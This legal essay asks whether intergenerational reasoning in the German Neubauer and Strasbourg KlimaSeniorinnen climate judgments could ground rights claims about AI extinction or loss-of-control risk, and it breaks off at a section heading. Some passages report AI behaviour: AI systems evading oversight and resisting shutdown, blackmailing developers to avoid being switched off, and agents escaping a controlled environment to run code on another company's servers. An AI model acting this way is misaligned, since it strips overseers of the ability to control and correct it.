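# Intergenerational rights in climate judgments and existential risk from AI

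## The question and the legal terms it needs

Human rights law limits what states may do to people and obliges states to protect them. Courts mostly apply it after the harm is done. Someone who has suffered an injury, an unlawful search or the death of a relative shows that the state was responsible and asks the judges to find a violation. Human extinction does not fit this procedure, because nobody would be left to bring the claim or hear it. If human rights law has any bearing on extinction, courts have to apply it beforehand, on behalf of people who are still alive and against a harm that may never happen.

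In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a climate statute violated young people's rights because it postponed too much of the emissions cutting until after 2030. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland's weak climate policy breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and it took the burden on later generations into account. Both courts relied partly on future burdens to find a present breach. It is an open question whether, by the same reasoning, the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence, or of people losing control over AI systems, could count as an impact on the rights of people living today.

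### Interference and the duty of protection

A state can breach a right by acting or by failing to act. If a city bans a woman from driving on the busy street where she lives, it restricts her freedom. Lawyers call state action that restricts a protected right an interference, and the state must justify it. The city needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim for the ban, and the ban must not go further than the aim warrants.

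Now suppose that the city leaves her alone, but lorries race past her front door all day. The city has done nothing to her; the drivers are the danger. She may still have a complaint, because states also have a duty of protection, which is a duty to guard people against harm from others or from events. (In European human rights law the usual name is "positive obligation".)

Courts review the second kind of complaint more leniently because it has no single remedy. In the street example, the city can simply lift an unjustified driving ban, but it could deal with the lorries by lowering the speed limit, putting in speed humps, installing cameras or building a bypass. Each option costs money or restricts somebody else, including the lorry drivers, who have rights too. Choosing between these options is an ordinary political decision, and judges hesitate to make it in place of an elected council.

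The German court gave much the same reason in the *Neubauer* decision, formally the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). Rights against interference prohibit particular conduct, whereas duties of protection are "essentially unspecified", so the legislature has room to decide how to meet them. The court therefore finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions at all, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the goal, or if they fall significantly short of it. In the court's view, letting climate change run its course and relying on adaptation alone would be completely inadequate, but a policy that is merely unambitious can pass. The European court also leaves states room for choice, which it calls the "margin of appreciation", though how much depends on the right and the subject.

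This difference in strictness matters for AI because private companies build the most advanced systems, and a complaint that the state lets them do so looks, at least at first, like the complaint about the lorries. A claimant who keeps to that kind of complaint faces the lenient test. The young Germans in *Neubauer* lost on the duty of protection but won their argument about the restrictions that the statute would later force on their freedom.

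Both kinds of complaint can be brought before the damage occurs. The Bundesverfassungsgericht said that the duty of protection is "also oriented towards the future". It also rejected the argument that a risk of future harm cannot be a present violation, and was most definite about this where a course of events can no longer be corrected once it has begun. The remaining difficulties are who may invoke rights law before the harm, against whom, and how much must be known first.

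### The two courts and who may complain

The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe reviews whether statutes and other acts of German public authorities comply with the German constitution, the Basic Law. Anyone who claims that the state has violated their own fundamental rights can lodge a constitutional complaint. The court can strike down a statute, or it can declare the statute incompatible with the constitution but leave it in force temporarily and set a deadline for fixing it. It did this in 2021, when it gave the legislature until 31 December 2022 to write proper rules for the emission targets after 2030. Its decisions bind the German parliament, government, courts and administration, but they have no binding force abroad.

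The European Court of Human Rights sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, all parties to the Convention. Applicants must normally go through their national courts first. The Strasbourg court can declare that a state has violated the Convention, order compensation and sometimes indicate what else the state should do, but it cannot strike down a national law. The judgment binds the losing state, and a committee of the member governments supervises compliance. Other states are not formally bound but tend to pay attention, because a later applicant can raise the same point against them.

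Both courts review what states do, so a complainant cannot take an AI developer to either. Neither court has jurisdiction over the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. At most, a favourable ruling could directly make a European state regulate within its own reach or press for rules elsewhere.

An applicant in Strasbourg must have "victim status", which means that the act or omission affects him or her personally and directly. The Convention excludes the *actio popularis*, a claim that someone brings in the general interest without being personally affected. German law similarly requires that the measure affect the complainant presently, individually and directly.

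In Germany, at least, a complaint about extinction would not fail merely because extinction threatens everyone alike. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that very large numbers of affected people do not stop any one of them from being individually affected, and that a complainant need not be worse off than the rest of the population. It also held that the unborn have no fundamental rights of their own at present. The state may well owe future generations protection, but only as an objective duty, which binds the state without giving any particular person a right to enforce it. Much of what makes extinction seem so bad to many people is the loss of all the generations that would have followed, but under this ruling nobody can sue on their behalf, so a complaint has to rest on what living people stand to lose.

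### Extinction and loss of control

Public debate often conflates extinction with loss of control. Extinction here means the death of all human beings. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would not qualify, because it would leave survivors and quite possibly courts. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that shape their lives.

Published definitions of loss of control vary widely, even though lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to write the idea into rules for developers. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. These could arise if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Experts disagree widely about how likely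 this is.

Extinction and loss of control can each occur without the other. Suppose that a small group of people asks an AI system to design a pathogen, the system does exactly what they tell it, and the pathogen kills everyone. Humanity is extinct, but the system never escaped human control. Or suppose that AI systems come to run a country's power grid, payments and welfare decisions, and the officials nominally in charge discover that they can't change the systems' goals or switch the systems off. Nobody dies, but people have lost control, perhaps for good.

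Extinction and loss of control can coincide, and many people have in mind an AI system that nobody can stop and that kills everyone. The law still has reason to treat them separately. Extinction mainly concerns the right to life. Loss of control may leave everyone alive but take away their freedom, privacy or say in government. Those people could complain to a court, if any court still had the power to help them.

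### What "rights impact" can mean

The phrase "rights impact" covers several different things, and a claim about AI can be right under one meaning and wrong under another.

The strongest meaning is a breach by a state. If the woman on the busy street goes to court and the judges find that the city did nothing about the lorries, the city has violated her right. A weaker meaning is a risk that triggers a state's duty to act. The lorries create such a risk as soon as they start speeding, before they hit anyone. If the city responds with a sensible speed limit, it has met its duty and there is no breach. Showing that extinction by AI is the kind of risk that states must address therefore does not show that any state has violated a right. That also requires assessing what the state has done so far, under the lenient test.

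The remaining meaning concerns companies. The haulage firm that owns the lorries is not a party to any human rights treaty. But under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 set of standards that is not itself legally binding, the firm should find out whether its operations harm people and prevent or reduce any harm. This process is called human rights due diligence, and the harm the firm looks for is called an "adverse impact", which can exist even where no state is in breach. The UN human rights office applied the idea to AI in a report of 18 June 2026. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), the report treated due diligence as the foundational concept and set out what states owe across the whole life cycle of an AI system.

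### Türk's speech and the argument by analogy

On 7 September 2026 the head of that office, Volker Türk, told the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk". In the same speech (*HRC63*, 2026), he asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, meaning limits on what AI may ever do. He also demanded independent verification. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (Katanich, 2026) connected the remark with an incident that came to light in July, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly controlled environment and ran code on dozens of another company's servers.

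Türk did not define the existential risk he had in mind, but his examples are about control. Farge's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that Türk's office spoke of risks that include disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems. Such disruptions would be serious but need not amount to extinction or loss of control as defined above.

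A week later he followed up with an open letter that clearly resembles the climate cases. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the world is "on the cusp of irreversible change", which will affect generations to come. People now entering adulthood will inherit the consequences of today's decisions without having had a say in them. The few states that host the leading companies have "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly, as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) quotes him.

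None of this is law. The Human Rights Council cannot bind states, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) pointed out, and in September 2026 there was no international agreement on red lines. The European Union bans some uses of AI on people, such as social scoring, but those bans do not limit what a system may be capable of. Not everyone at the UN shares Türk's tone. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reported later that month. A court would probably treat her point as a question about evidence.

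Türk's language shows that the question has reached the UN's highest human rights official, but not that the climate judgments answer it. An argument by analogy must identify the features that decided the first case and show that the second shares them; a resemblance is not enough. Suppose a court has ordered a city to keep lorries off a street beside a hospital at night because the noise wakes the patients. The ruling is a good argument for keeping loud motorbikes away too, but not for keeping out a parked lorry, even though the lorry looks much more like the original case.

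Extinction is worse than climate change, and the gravity of a danger counts when judges decide how much protection a state owes. But a graver danger still falls outside a ruling if the court's reasons don't apply to it. The Karlsruhe court's reasons included the physical fact that CO2 is virtually impossible to remove from the atmosphere once emitted, and Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to take climate action. An argument that extends the decision to AI needs a substitute for each.

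## Neubauer: future restrictions as a present interference with freedom

The Federal Climate Change Act of 12 December 2019 was Germany's first comprehensive climate statute. It required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, and set yearly limits for six sectors. Industry, for instance, could emit 186 million tonnes in 2020 but only 140 million in 2030. The Act set no limits for the years after 2030. The government was to set them in 2025 by ordinance, a regulation that ministers issue under powers granted by parliament. The Bundestag, the lower house, had to consent, but if it did not consider the ordinance within six sitting weeks, it was deemed to have consented. The Act included greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 only as a long-term goal.

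Four groups of people lodged constitutional complaints. One group, which included two environmental associations, filed in 2018, before there was a climate statute, and later redirected its complaint against the Act. The other three complaints came from ten German minors; nine people from German islands and coastal areas, mostly adolescents and young adults; and fifteen people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. The case is usually named after Luisa Neubauer, a campaigner with the youth movement Fridays for Future.

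The complainants argued mainly that the state was failing to protect their lives, health and property, because the Act's emissions limits were too loose to hold global warming to 1.5°C. They also warned that Germany would use up its share of emissions early and then need an "emergency stop". The Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected the main argument and based its decision on this warning.

### Why the claim to protection failed

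The court agreed that the state has a duty to protect against climate change, but it applied the lenient test it uses for such duties. A strategy that reduced emissions without aiming at climate neutrality would have been manifestly unsuitable, because the planet keeps warming as long as CO2 accumulates. The Act did aim at neutrality, so the complainants had to show that it fell significantly short of protecting life and health. They tried to show this at every level of the policy.

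The complainants first argued that the Act was based on too weak a target, the Paris Agreement's aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate science, had reported lower risks at 1.5°C than at 2°C. These included the risk of crossing tipping points, beyond which ice sheets or permafrost change abruptly and often for good. The court replied that a scientific report cannot determine how much warming to accept, because that is a value judgment. The IPCC had also documented wide uncertainties, which in the court's view gave parliament more room to decide.

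The complainants then argued that a 55% cut would miss even the Paris target. The court partly agreed, because the figure dated from 2010, when the government had presumably been aiming at 2°C. But the judges did not rule out that Germany could protect people's health in a world 2°C warmer by adapting to it, for example by keeping corridors open for cool air in cities and leaving flood-prone land along rivers free of buildings. Finally, the complainants cited two studies predicting that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51% or 52.2%. The court answered that the state still had time to make up the shortfall before 2030.

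The court's reliance on adaptation is the weakest part of this reasoning. It cited a 2015 government report that forecast medium to high adaptive capacity in the near future, which is little evidence of how Germany would adapt to a much warmer world. Buser (2022), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, called the assumption somewhat optimistic and noted that the judges gave no scientific evidence for it. The court made a similar assumption about houses and land. Gegenwart, in *The Intertemporal Guarantee of Freedom*, observed that this second assumption soon looked doubtful, after floods killed 189 people in Germany and left even more homeless.

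Some complainants also claimed a right to an "ecological minimum standard of living" or to a future consistent with human dignity. The court did not decide whether such rights exist, but it accepted that the state must protect people against environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions", a phrase from one of its 2010 orders. It found no breach of that obligation. Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and put emission targets into law, and the court considered it enough, even for dangers of this size, that further efforts within this framework could still prevent a catastrophe.

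### How a permission to emit came to restrict freedom

Only the 2018 complaint had explicitly discussed later climate measures as a threat to freedom in general. But the court reviews a statute against every relevant fundamental right, whether or not the complainants rely on it. It therefore asked how the Act would affect the complainants' freedom after 2030.

The court's reasoning starts from Article 20a of the Basic Law, under which "the state shall protect the natural foundations of life and animals", mindful of its responsibility towards future generations. Nobody can sue under this article alone. It has been in the constitution since 1994 as an objective of the state, and Aust (2022) recalls in *Climate Protection Act Case, Order of the First Senate* that some commentators had dismissed it as constitutional poetry. The court held that the article binds parliament and that judges can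 review whether parliament complies. It explained that politicians work in election cycles and that future generations, who will suffer most from environmental damage, have no voice in today's politics. The article is meant to correct for this, and it could not do so if everyday politics alone determined its meaning.

Article 20a does not specify a temperature limit, so the court judged the Act against the Paris target, a political goal that parliament had declared to be the Act's basis in its first section. The court reasoned that parliament, by adopting this target, had spelled out what the constitution requires. Parliament must therefore keep to the target unless it changes course openly, in a public legislative process. It would have to justify a weaker target, for example with new research showing that warming does less damage than scientists now fear.

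The court also addressed the objection that Germany, with about 2% of the world's emissions, cannot stop climate change. It replied that climate protection depends on states trusting each other to do their part, so Germany must not give others a reason to hold back. In *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the constitutional lawyer Mathias Hong compares this to a rescue in which it takes three people to pull a heavy man out of the water. None of them may stay on the shore just because one rescuer is not enough.

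Warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 that people have emitted, because most of the gas stays in the atmosphere and no known method removes it on a large scale. Any temperature limit therefore leaves a roughly fixed amount that people can still emit, called the carbon budget. Every tonne that the Act permitted before 2030 irreversibly reduced the budget left for later years.

As the budget shrinks, Article 20a gains weight against other interests. Once the budget is used up, the state may allow activities that emit CO2 only where the freedom they serve outweighs the need to protect the climate, which will happen less and less often. People can ordinarily invoke their fundamental rights against an unreasonable restriction, but what counts as reasonable depends partly on how urgent climate action has become. Rationing car journeys in a way that the court would strike down today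 might be lawful, or even obligatory, in 2035. The emissions that the Act allowed therefore weakened the complainants' defence against later restrictions.

Future restrictions on emissions would affect almost every freedom. The Basic Law protects a general freedom of action, which covers practically anything a person may want to do, and practically everything people do causes emissions, directly or indirectly. The court mentioned heating, cooking and even wearing clothes, since clothing and footwear account for about 8% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

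The court coined a term for this effect, *eingriffsähnliche Vorwirkung*, which its translators rendered as "advance interference-like effect". The Act irreversibly committed the state to restricting the complainants' freedom later. This was not an ordinary interference, because the Act did not yet forbid them anything, but the court still demanded the kind of justification that an interference requires.

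### A legal effect as well as a factual one

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), a press release, states that this effect arises "not only de facto, but also de jure". To see the distinction, suppose that a town draws its water from a reservoir, and a bylaw forbids the council to let the level fall below a red line. In June the council allows everyone to water their lawns. By August the water is close to the line and the council has to ban garden hoses, a decision that the bylaw and the June permission had together settled in advance.

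Without the bylaw, people might still run short of water in August, but that would be a factual consequence of the lawn-watering, and the council could respond as it pleased or do nothing. In *Neubauer*, Article 20a and the Paris target correspond to the bylaw. Without them, the judges would have had a forecast that life might become harder after 2030, but no future restriction that they could trace to the Act.

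By the same reasoning, the court found that the complainants had not come to court too early. The Act affected them presently and directly because the risk of later restrictions was built into it, even though another law would have to impose them. If the complainants had waited for that law, much of the budget would have been used up, and a judgment could not have restored it.

The state can justify an interference if the statute complies with the rest of the constitution, including Article 20a, and is proportionate. Proportionality normally means that a restriction must not go further than its purpose warrants, but here the court applied it to how burdens are distributed over time. One generation must not use up much of the carbon budget while making only a small part of the effort to cut emissions, if this leaves later generations with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. The court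 calls fundamental rights, understood this way, "intertemporal guarantees of freedom".

Judges have to apply this test now, "while it is still possible to change course". By 2035 a drastic measure may well be proportionate, because the emergency will then be real. A court that reviewed only the measure then would have to uphold it and could do nothing about the generous emission allowances that had made it necessary.

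How harsh the restrictions are depends on when alternatives become available as well as on how much CO2 can still be emitted. If the state prohibits CO2-producing vehicles, people lose much of their mobility unless clean transport is widely available by then. Such alternatives take years to develop, and the state cannot produce them all. The court therefore wanted parliament to announce early, and in some detail, how fast the emission limits would fall, so that companies and households could prepare.

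### The German carbon budget

The judges took their figures from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body that had worked from the IPCC's estimates. From 2018 onwards, the world could emit 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2 and have a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of staying within 2°C. The Advisory Council chose a limit of 1.75°C, also with a 67% chance, and allotted Germany 1.1% of the remaining emissions, equal to its share of the world's population. That left Germany with 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020.

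The Act's yearly limits for 2020 to 2030 added up to about 7 gigatonnes. They covered all greenhouse gases, whereas the budget counts only CO2, which makes up around 88% of German emissions. The Act therefore permitted a little over 6 gigatonnes of CO2, which left less than 1 gigatonne of the budget for the period after 2030. Germany could still emit 543 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030 under the Act, and at that rate the remainder would barely last another year. Even less would actually remain, because the Act's limits left out land use and Germany's share of international aviation and shipping.

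Based on these numbers, the Act seems to have violated Article 20a, but the court declined to say so because nobody knows the size of the budget precisely. According to the IPCC, uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could shift the global figure by 400 gigatonnes in either direction, which is nearly as much as the whole budget for 1.5°C. Uncertainty about past warming and about future emissions of other gases could each shift it by another 250 gigatonnes either way. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands might reduce it by up to 100 gigatonnes. Germany's share is also open to dispute, since neither the Basic Law nor the Paris Agreement contains a formula for dividing the global budget between countries.

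The court rejected the federal government's view that the uncertainties were too large for any conclusions. The estimates could err in both directions, so the real budget might also be smaller. Where damage may be serious or irreversible, Article 20a obliges parliament to take account even of "mere indications" if they are sufficiently reliable, and the IPCC's estimates had gone through quality assurance. Parliament had to take them seriously but did not have to treat 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact ceiling. On the Advisory Council's figures, the Act would nearly exhaust the budget by 2030 but not exceed it, and with such wide margins of error the court could not establish that parliament had overstepped its discretion.

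When the judges assessed proportionality, they still could not tell whether the restrictions after 2030 would be unbearable, but the risk was considerable. The court cited its 1978 Kalkar decision, on a nuclear reactor, for the principle that a legislature that accepts a considerable risk to fundamental rights may have to keep it to a minimum. The Act did too little to contain the risk because it left the period after 2030 almost unplanned. The court therefore let the emission limits up to 2030 stand because of the uncertainty, but did not accept it as a justification for the lack of rules for later years.

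### A narrow order and a broad response

The judges unanimously declared the Act unconstitutional, but only to the extent that it lacked adequate rules for emission reductions from 2031 onwards. They left the limits up to 2030 unchanged. For the later period, the Act provided for a single government plan, in 2025, which might come too late and might not reach far enough ahead, and it did not say when further plans had to follow. The judges also held that Parliament had to set the yearly emission amounts itself or give ministers proper criteria for doing so, because decisions of such importance for fundamental rights belong in a public legislative process.

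Parliament went much further than this. The court published its decision on 29 April 2021, five months before a general election in which climate policy was a leading theme. The government announced new targets within two weeks. The amended Act, in force from 31 August, raised the required cut for 2030 from 55% to 65% (Minnerop, 2021, *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’ of Climate Targets*). It also added a target of 88% for 2040 and brought neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

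Buser notes that the ruling does not explain all of this, since new EU obligations pushed in the same direction. But he also shows why a narrow order could have such a wide effect. If parliament had kept the limits up to 2030 and only specified the emission cuts that had to follow, those cuts would have looked alarmingly steep to industry and voters. He thinks parliament has "trapped itself", because a later majority that wants weaker targets will need new evidence that climate change is less dangerous than people assume.

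### Unborn people and people abroad

The intertemporal guarantee of freedom protects people who are alive now and will be subject to German law later. The state owes the unborn only an objective duty. Under Article 20a, this duty includes leaving nature in a condition that later generations can preserve without "radical abstinence".

Unborn people may still benefit, as long as their interests coincide with those of someone living. A complainant who was fifteen in 2021 wants a tolerable life in 2050, and a person born in 2035 will also benefit from any protection she wins. Minnerop therefore credits the court with protecting future generations indirectly. But if a burden fell only after everyone now alive had died, no complainant could say that it would restrict their own freedom.

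The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal lost altogether. They could not rely on the guarantee of freedom, because German restrictions after 2030 will not apply to them. The court left open whether Germany owes them protection. Even if it does, the judges said, the duty would have to differ from the one towards people in Germany, since the German state can't build dykes or change irrigation systems in other countries. To judge whether protection is sufficient, a court must look at emission cuts and adaptation together, and for people abroad, Germany can only cut emissions. The judges therefore could not establish that Germany had fallen significantly short, and they considered its commitment to the Paris Agreement and its domestic measures enough.

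The successful part of the case concerns the burdens of climate policy, so it helps people in a rich country who will have to change how they live, but not people in poorer countries who are endangered by floods and storms. Aust reports the criticism that the court in effect treated people as more or less worthy of protection depending on where they live. He attributes the outcome to the doctrine, which covers only future restrictions within Germany.

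### Objections to the reasoning

Buser argues that the court's reasoning is circular. Whether one generation is using too much of the national carbon budget depends on the size of that budget, which the court said it could not determine. Without an estimate, he argues, the doctrine has only symbolic value. He thinks that where the danger is extreme, uncertainty should instead place the burden of proof on the state, which should have to show a high likelihood that the world will not reach tipping points.

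He also thinks the judges could have identified an upper limit for Germany's share without making policy themselves. An equal share per person is the most generous formula that an industrialised country can defend under international climate law, because most others consider past emissions or wealth and would give Germany less. The court could have treated the result as a maximum and left parliament free to choose how to stay below it.

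Buser's criticism is a strong objection to any reading of *Neubauer* as a judicial cap on emissions, but a weaker one to what the court ordered. On the Advisory Council's figures, the transition after 2030 would be extremely abrupt. The court thought an orderly transition would still be conceivable if the budget were several gigatonnes larger, but Germany would have to start it in good time. Early planning was necessary in both cases, so the judges could require it without knowing which budget was correct.

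Minnerop doubts that early planning achieves much. If Germany uses up most of its carbon budget by 2030, a clear timetable for the following years will not restore any of it. She finds it "unfathomable" that the court accepted calculations for 1.75°C when the Paris Agreement obliges states to pursue 1.5°C. The judges said that 1.75°C was not particularly stringent and that parliament remains obliged to aim for 1.5°C, but they drew no consequences from this for the years before 2030.

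Minnerop's more basic objection is that the court treated the carbon budget as a "freedom budget", a stock of permissions to emit that the generations divide among themselves. She would ask instead whether the state is emitting as little as it can. If the budget was too large to begin with, a generation could share it fairly with later generations and still leave them a badly damaged climate.

Other critics question the legal construction. Aust finds that the court was not particularly specific about which right the Act violated. The court fell back on the general freedom of action, a right it had first interpreted this broadly in the 1950s, in a case about leaving the country. The vagueness is hard to avoid, because almost every activity produces emissions and nobody could know in 2021 which activities the state would restrict in 2035. But it makes the doctrine unusually broad where complainants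 must say what they stand to lose.

Behrendt (2024) goes further in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, calling it "not conceptually viable" to say that fundamental rights themselves have an intertemporal dimension. On her account, protection over time arises in the legal relationships that those rights establish between individuals, and between individuals and the state. The court therefore cannot avoid asking whether there are legal obligations towards people who will hold rights in the future. She believes such obligations are fully rooted in fundamental rights, which would give future generations a stronger position than the objective duty the court recognised.

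In his Verfassungsblog article, Hong rejects the suspicion that the judges invented the doctrine because the duty of protection had not produced the result they wanted. He grants that the right was new, but distinguishes how judges come upon an idea from whether the constitution supports it. Like a duty of protection, the intertemporal guarantee requires parliament to legislate, but it guards against restrictions that the state itself will impose.

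The label mattered because, as Minnerop points out, the court could not have applied the strict proportionality test without likening the Act to an interference. Hong's defence is persuasive for climate law, where the constitution will compel the state to restrict people's freedom. If a future hardship came from other people or from events, and the state had no obligation to restrict anyone, his distinction would fail and the complaint would be an ordinary claim to protection.

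### Attempts to take the doctrine further

In two later climate cases, both described on Verfassungsblog, the court limited the doctrine to complaints against a law that sets a binding total for emissions. One group of complainants wanted stricter climate laws from the German states, the *Länder*. The court refused to take up their complaints because no individual state has to reduce emissions by a particular amount, so a lax state law does not use up a budget that constitutional law will later enforce against that state. Other complainants wanted a speed limit on motorways. They failed because a complaint must in principle challenge the total emissions the law permits, not the absence of a single measure.

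Legal scholars have examined whether the doctrine could apply outside Germany. Gegenwart, whose examples all concern the climate, considered Switzerland, whose constitution calls for a balanced relationship between nature and its use by people. This provision could take the place of Article 20a, but the constitution contains no general freedom of action and requires courts to apply federal statutes even if they are unconstitutional. He saw more promise at the European Court of Human Rights, where climate applicants had relied on positive obligations and faced a wide margin of appreciation. An argument about future restrictions might get them a stricter review.

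Aust considered other global problems in relation to a different part of the ruling, the duty to seek international solutions. He writes that one could plausibly argue that the Basic Law expects the same cooperation on nuclear security, migration and pandemics. But he advises caution because the court derived the duty from the specific connection between climate change and Article 20a.

The doctrine seems to fit public debt and pensions less well than climate change, although they too can leave today's young people with the bill. The court even cited its decisions on the euro rescue for the idea that freedom has to be distributed over time and across generations. The German constitution also limits government borrowing, but a parliament that reaches the limit can choose among many taxes to raise and programmes to cut. It can also pay debts back, whereas nobody can yet take CO2 out of the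 air on the necessary scale. Pension promises may force later workers to pay higher contributions, unless parliament first raises the retirement age or changes the pension formula.

In both fields, present law makes later sacrifices likely but does not dictate which freedoms the state must restrict. By the standard of *Neubauer*, this is closer to a factual burden than a legal one. To extend the doctrine, a complainant would have to identify a rule that will compel the state to restrict people's freedom, and a loss that no later parliament can reverse.

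## KlimaSeniorinnen: burdens on future generations and duties owed now

The Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is a Swiss association of more than 2,000 women, with an average age of 73, who want better protection against climate change. In November 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss government and several federal authorities to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by at least 25% by 2020 and at least 50% by 2030. They pointed to evidence that heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older women. One of the four, Ruth Schaub, wore a pacemaker and had collapsed from the heat in her doctor's waiting room in August 2015.

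No Swiss authority or court examined whether the country was doing enough. The environment department replied that the women were pursuing the general public interest. On appeal, the Federal Administrative Court objected that climate change did not affect only women over 75. The Federal Supreme Court held in May 2020 that the alleged failings did not affect the four women directly enough, and it thought there was still time to keep warming below the critical limit. The association and the women then complained to Strasbourg. Schaub died during the proceedings, and her son continued her case.

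On 9 April 2024, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, whose decisions are final, ruled in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Sixteen of the 17 judges found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life and the home. All 17 found a violation of Article 6, the right of access to a court, because the Swiss courts had hardly engaged with the association's complaint.

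Both findings concern only the association, although the four women were the ones who had suffered in the heat. The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the women did not have victim status under Article 8 or under Article 2, the right to life, and declared those complaints inadmissible.

### Separate tests for individuals and associations

Climate change affects everyone in some way, which makes it hard to say who is a victim. In earlier cases, the court sometimes accepted complaints from anyone who belonged to a class of people at risk from a general measure. In a climate case, that class would include almost the whole population, so the court would in effect be hearing complaints in the general interest. But if it defined victims too narrowly, nobody could challenge even an obvious failure of government.

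The court therefore set a two-part test for individuals. The applicant must face a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects of climate change, with significant consequences, or a significant risk of them, for that person. There must also be a pressing need to protect the applicant individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. The court called this threshold "especially high". It considers, among other things, how likely the effects are, how soon they will come, how long they will last, and how vulnerable the applicant is.

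The four women did not meet the threshold for victim status. The court accepted that heatwaves had reduced their quality of life, but none of them had a critical medical condition that she could not manage with the help available in Switzerland or by taking reasonable precautions herself. Belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. They could not rely on future harm either, because the court recognises victims of future violations only in highly exceptional circumstances and requires "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the violation is likely to affect the person. This test is much stricter than the one in *Neubauer*, where the young complainants did not have to be worse off than other Germans.

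An association must meet different conditions. It must be lawfully established in the country concerned or have standing to act there. Its statutes must dedicate it to defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in the country. It must also be genuinely qualified and representative to act for people who face specific threats from climate change. To assess this, the court considers factors such as its membership, its non-profit character and how openly it is run. The association does not have to show that any of the people it represents would pass the test for individuals.

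The court gave several reasons for this allowance. Climate litigation is expensive and complicated, and most European states already let environmental associations go to court under certain conditions. Collective action may also be one of the only ways for people at a "distinct representational disadvantage" in politics to be heard. The reasons are specific to climate change, and the court said it was making the allowance "in this specific context", so an association worried about AI could not automatically claim the same treatment.

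On the same day, the court rejected a complaint by six young people from Portugal, *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, without examining its substance. The complaint against Portugal failed because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts first. The court also held that the other 32 states had no jurisdiction over them, because jurisdiction under the Convention is mainly territorial and a state does not acquire it over people abroad merely because its emissions reach them. The Strasbourg doctrine therefore offers people outside the emitting country even less than *Neubauer* offered the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, since the German court at least left open whether the state owed them protection.

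### Why future generations matter if they have no rights yet

The European Court of Human Rights used the phrase "intergenerational burden-sharing" for the division of the burdens of climate change and climate policy between generations, both living and not yet born. When it explained the legal relevance of this division in paragraph 420, it first said that states' obligations under the Convention extend only to people "currently alive" who are within the state's jurisdiction at the time. A person who will be born in 2060 has no Convention right today, and nobody can bring a claim on that person's behalf.

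The court then observed that later generations are likely to bear an increasingly severe burden because of today's failures, and that they cannot take part in the decisions that cause it. It also recalled that the states had promised, in the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, to protect the climate for present and future generations. From this it concluded that there is a particularly serious risk of short-term interests prevailing over the need for sustainable policy, and that this risk adds "justification for the possibility of judicial review".

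Suppose the owners in a block of flats vote every year to put off repairing the roof. People who buy flats there in ten years will pay for the damage, but they have no vote now. If the woman on the top floor already has water coming through her ceiling and goes to court, the judge does not have to treat the future buyers as parties. But the judge still has reason to look harder at the vote, because the owners could pass the cost on to people who had no say in it.

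In paragraph 420, future generations are in the position of the later buyers. Their situation is a reason not to leave the matter entirely to politics, but a living person must still have a complaint. The German court had reasoned similarly about election cycles and future generations' lack of a voice, but Article 20a of the Basic Law gave it an objective duty to enforce. The Convention has no such article, and the Strasbourg court relied on the climate treaty to interpret rights that living people already have.

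The burden on later generations also affects what states must do. Under the judgment, each state must reduce its emissions substantially and progressively, so as to reach net neutrality in principle within three decades. The Court adds in paragraph 549 that states must take immediate action and set adequate intermediate targets, both to make this feasible "and to avoid a disproportionate burden on future generations". A government that promises neutrality for 2050 without planning for the years before it postpones most of the work, and so breaches the Convention now, even though the harm may lie decades ahead.

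A burden on people without rights can shape a duty owed to other people. This causes little difficulty in climate policy because, as in *Neubauer*, the living and the unborn need the same emission cuts. The *KlimaSeniorinnen* court said that states should secure the rights of those affected now and of people within their jurisdiction whose rights may later be severely and irreversibly affected. It did not have to decide what would happen if the interests of the living and the unborn conflicted.

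### Causation and the accepted facts

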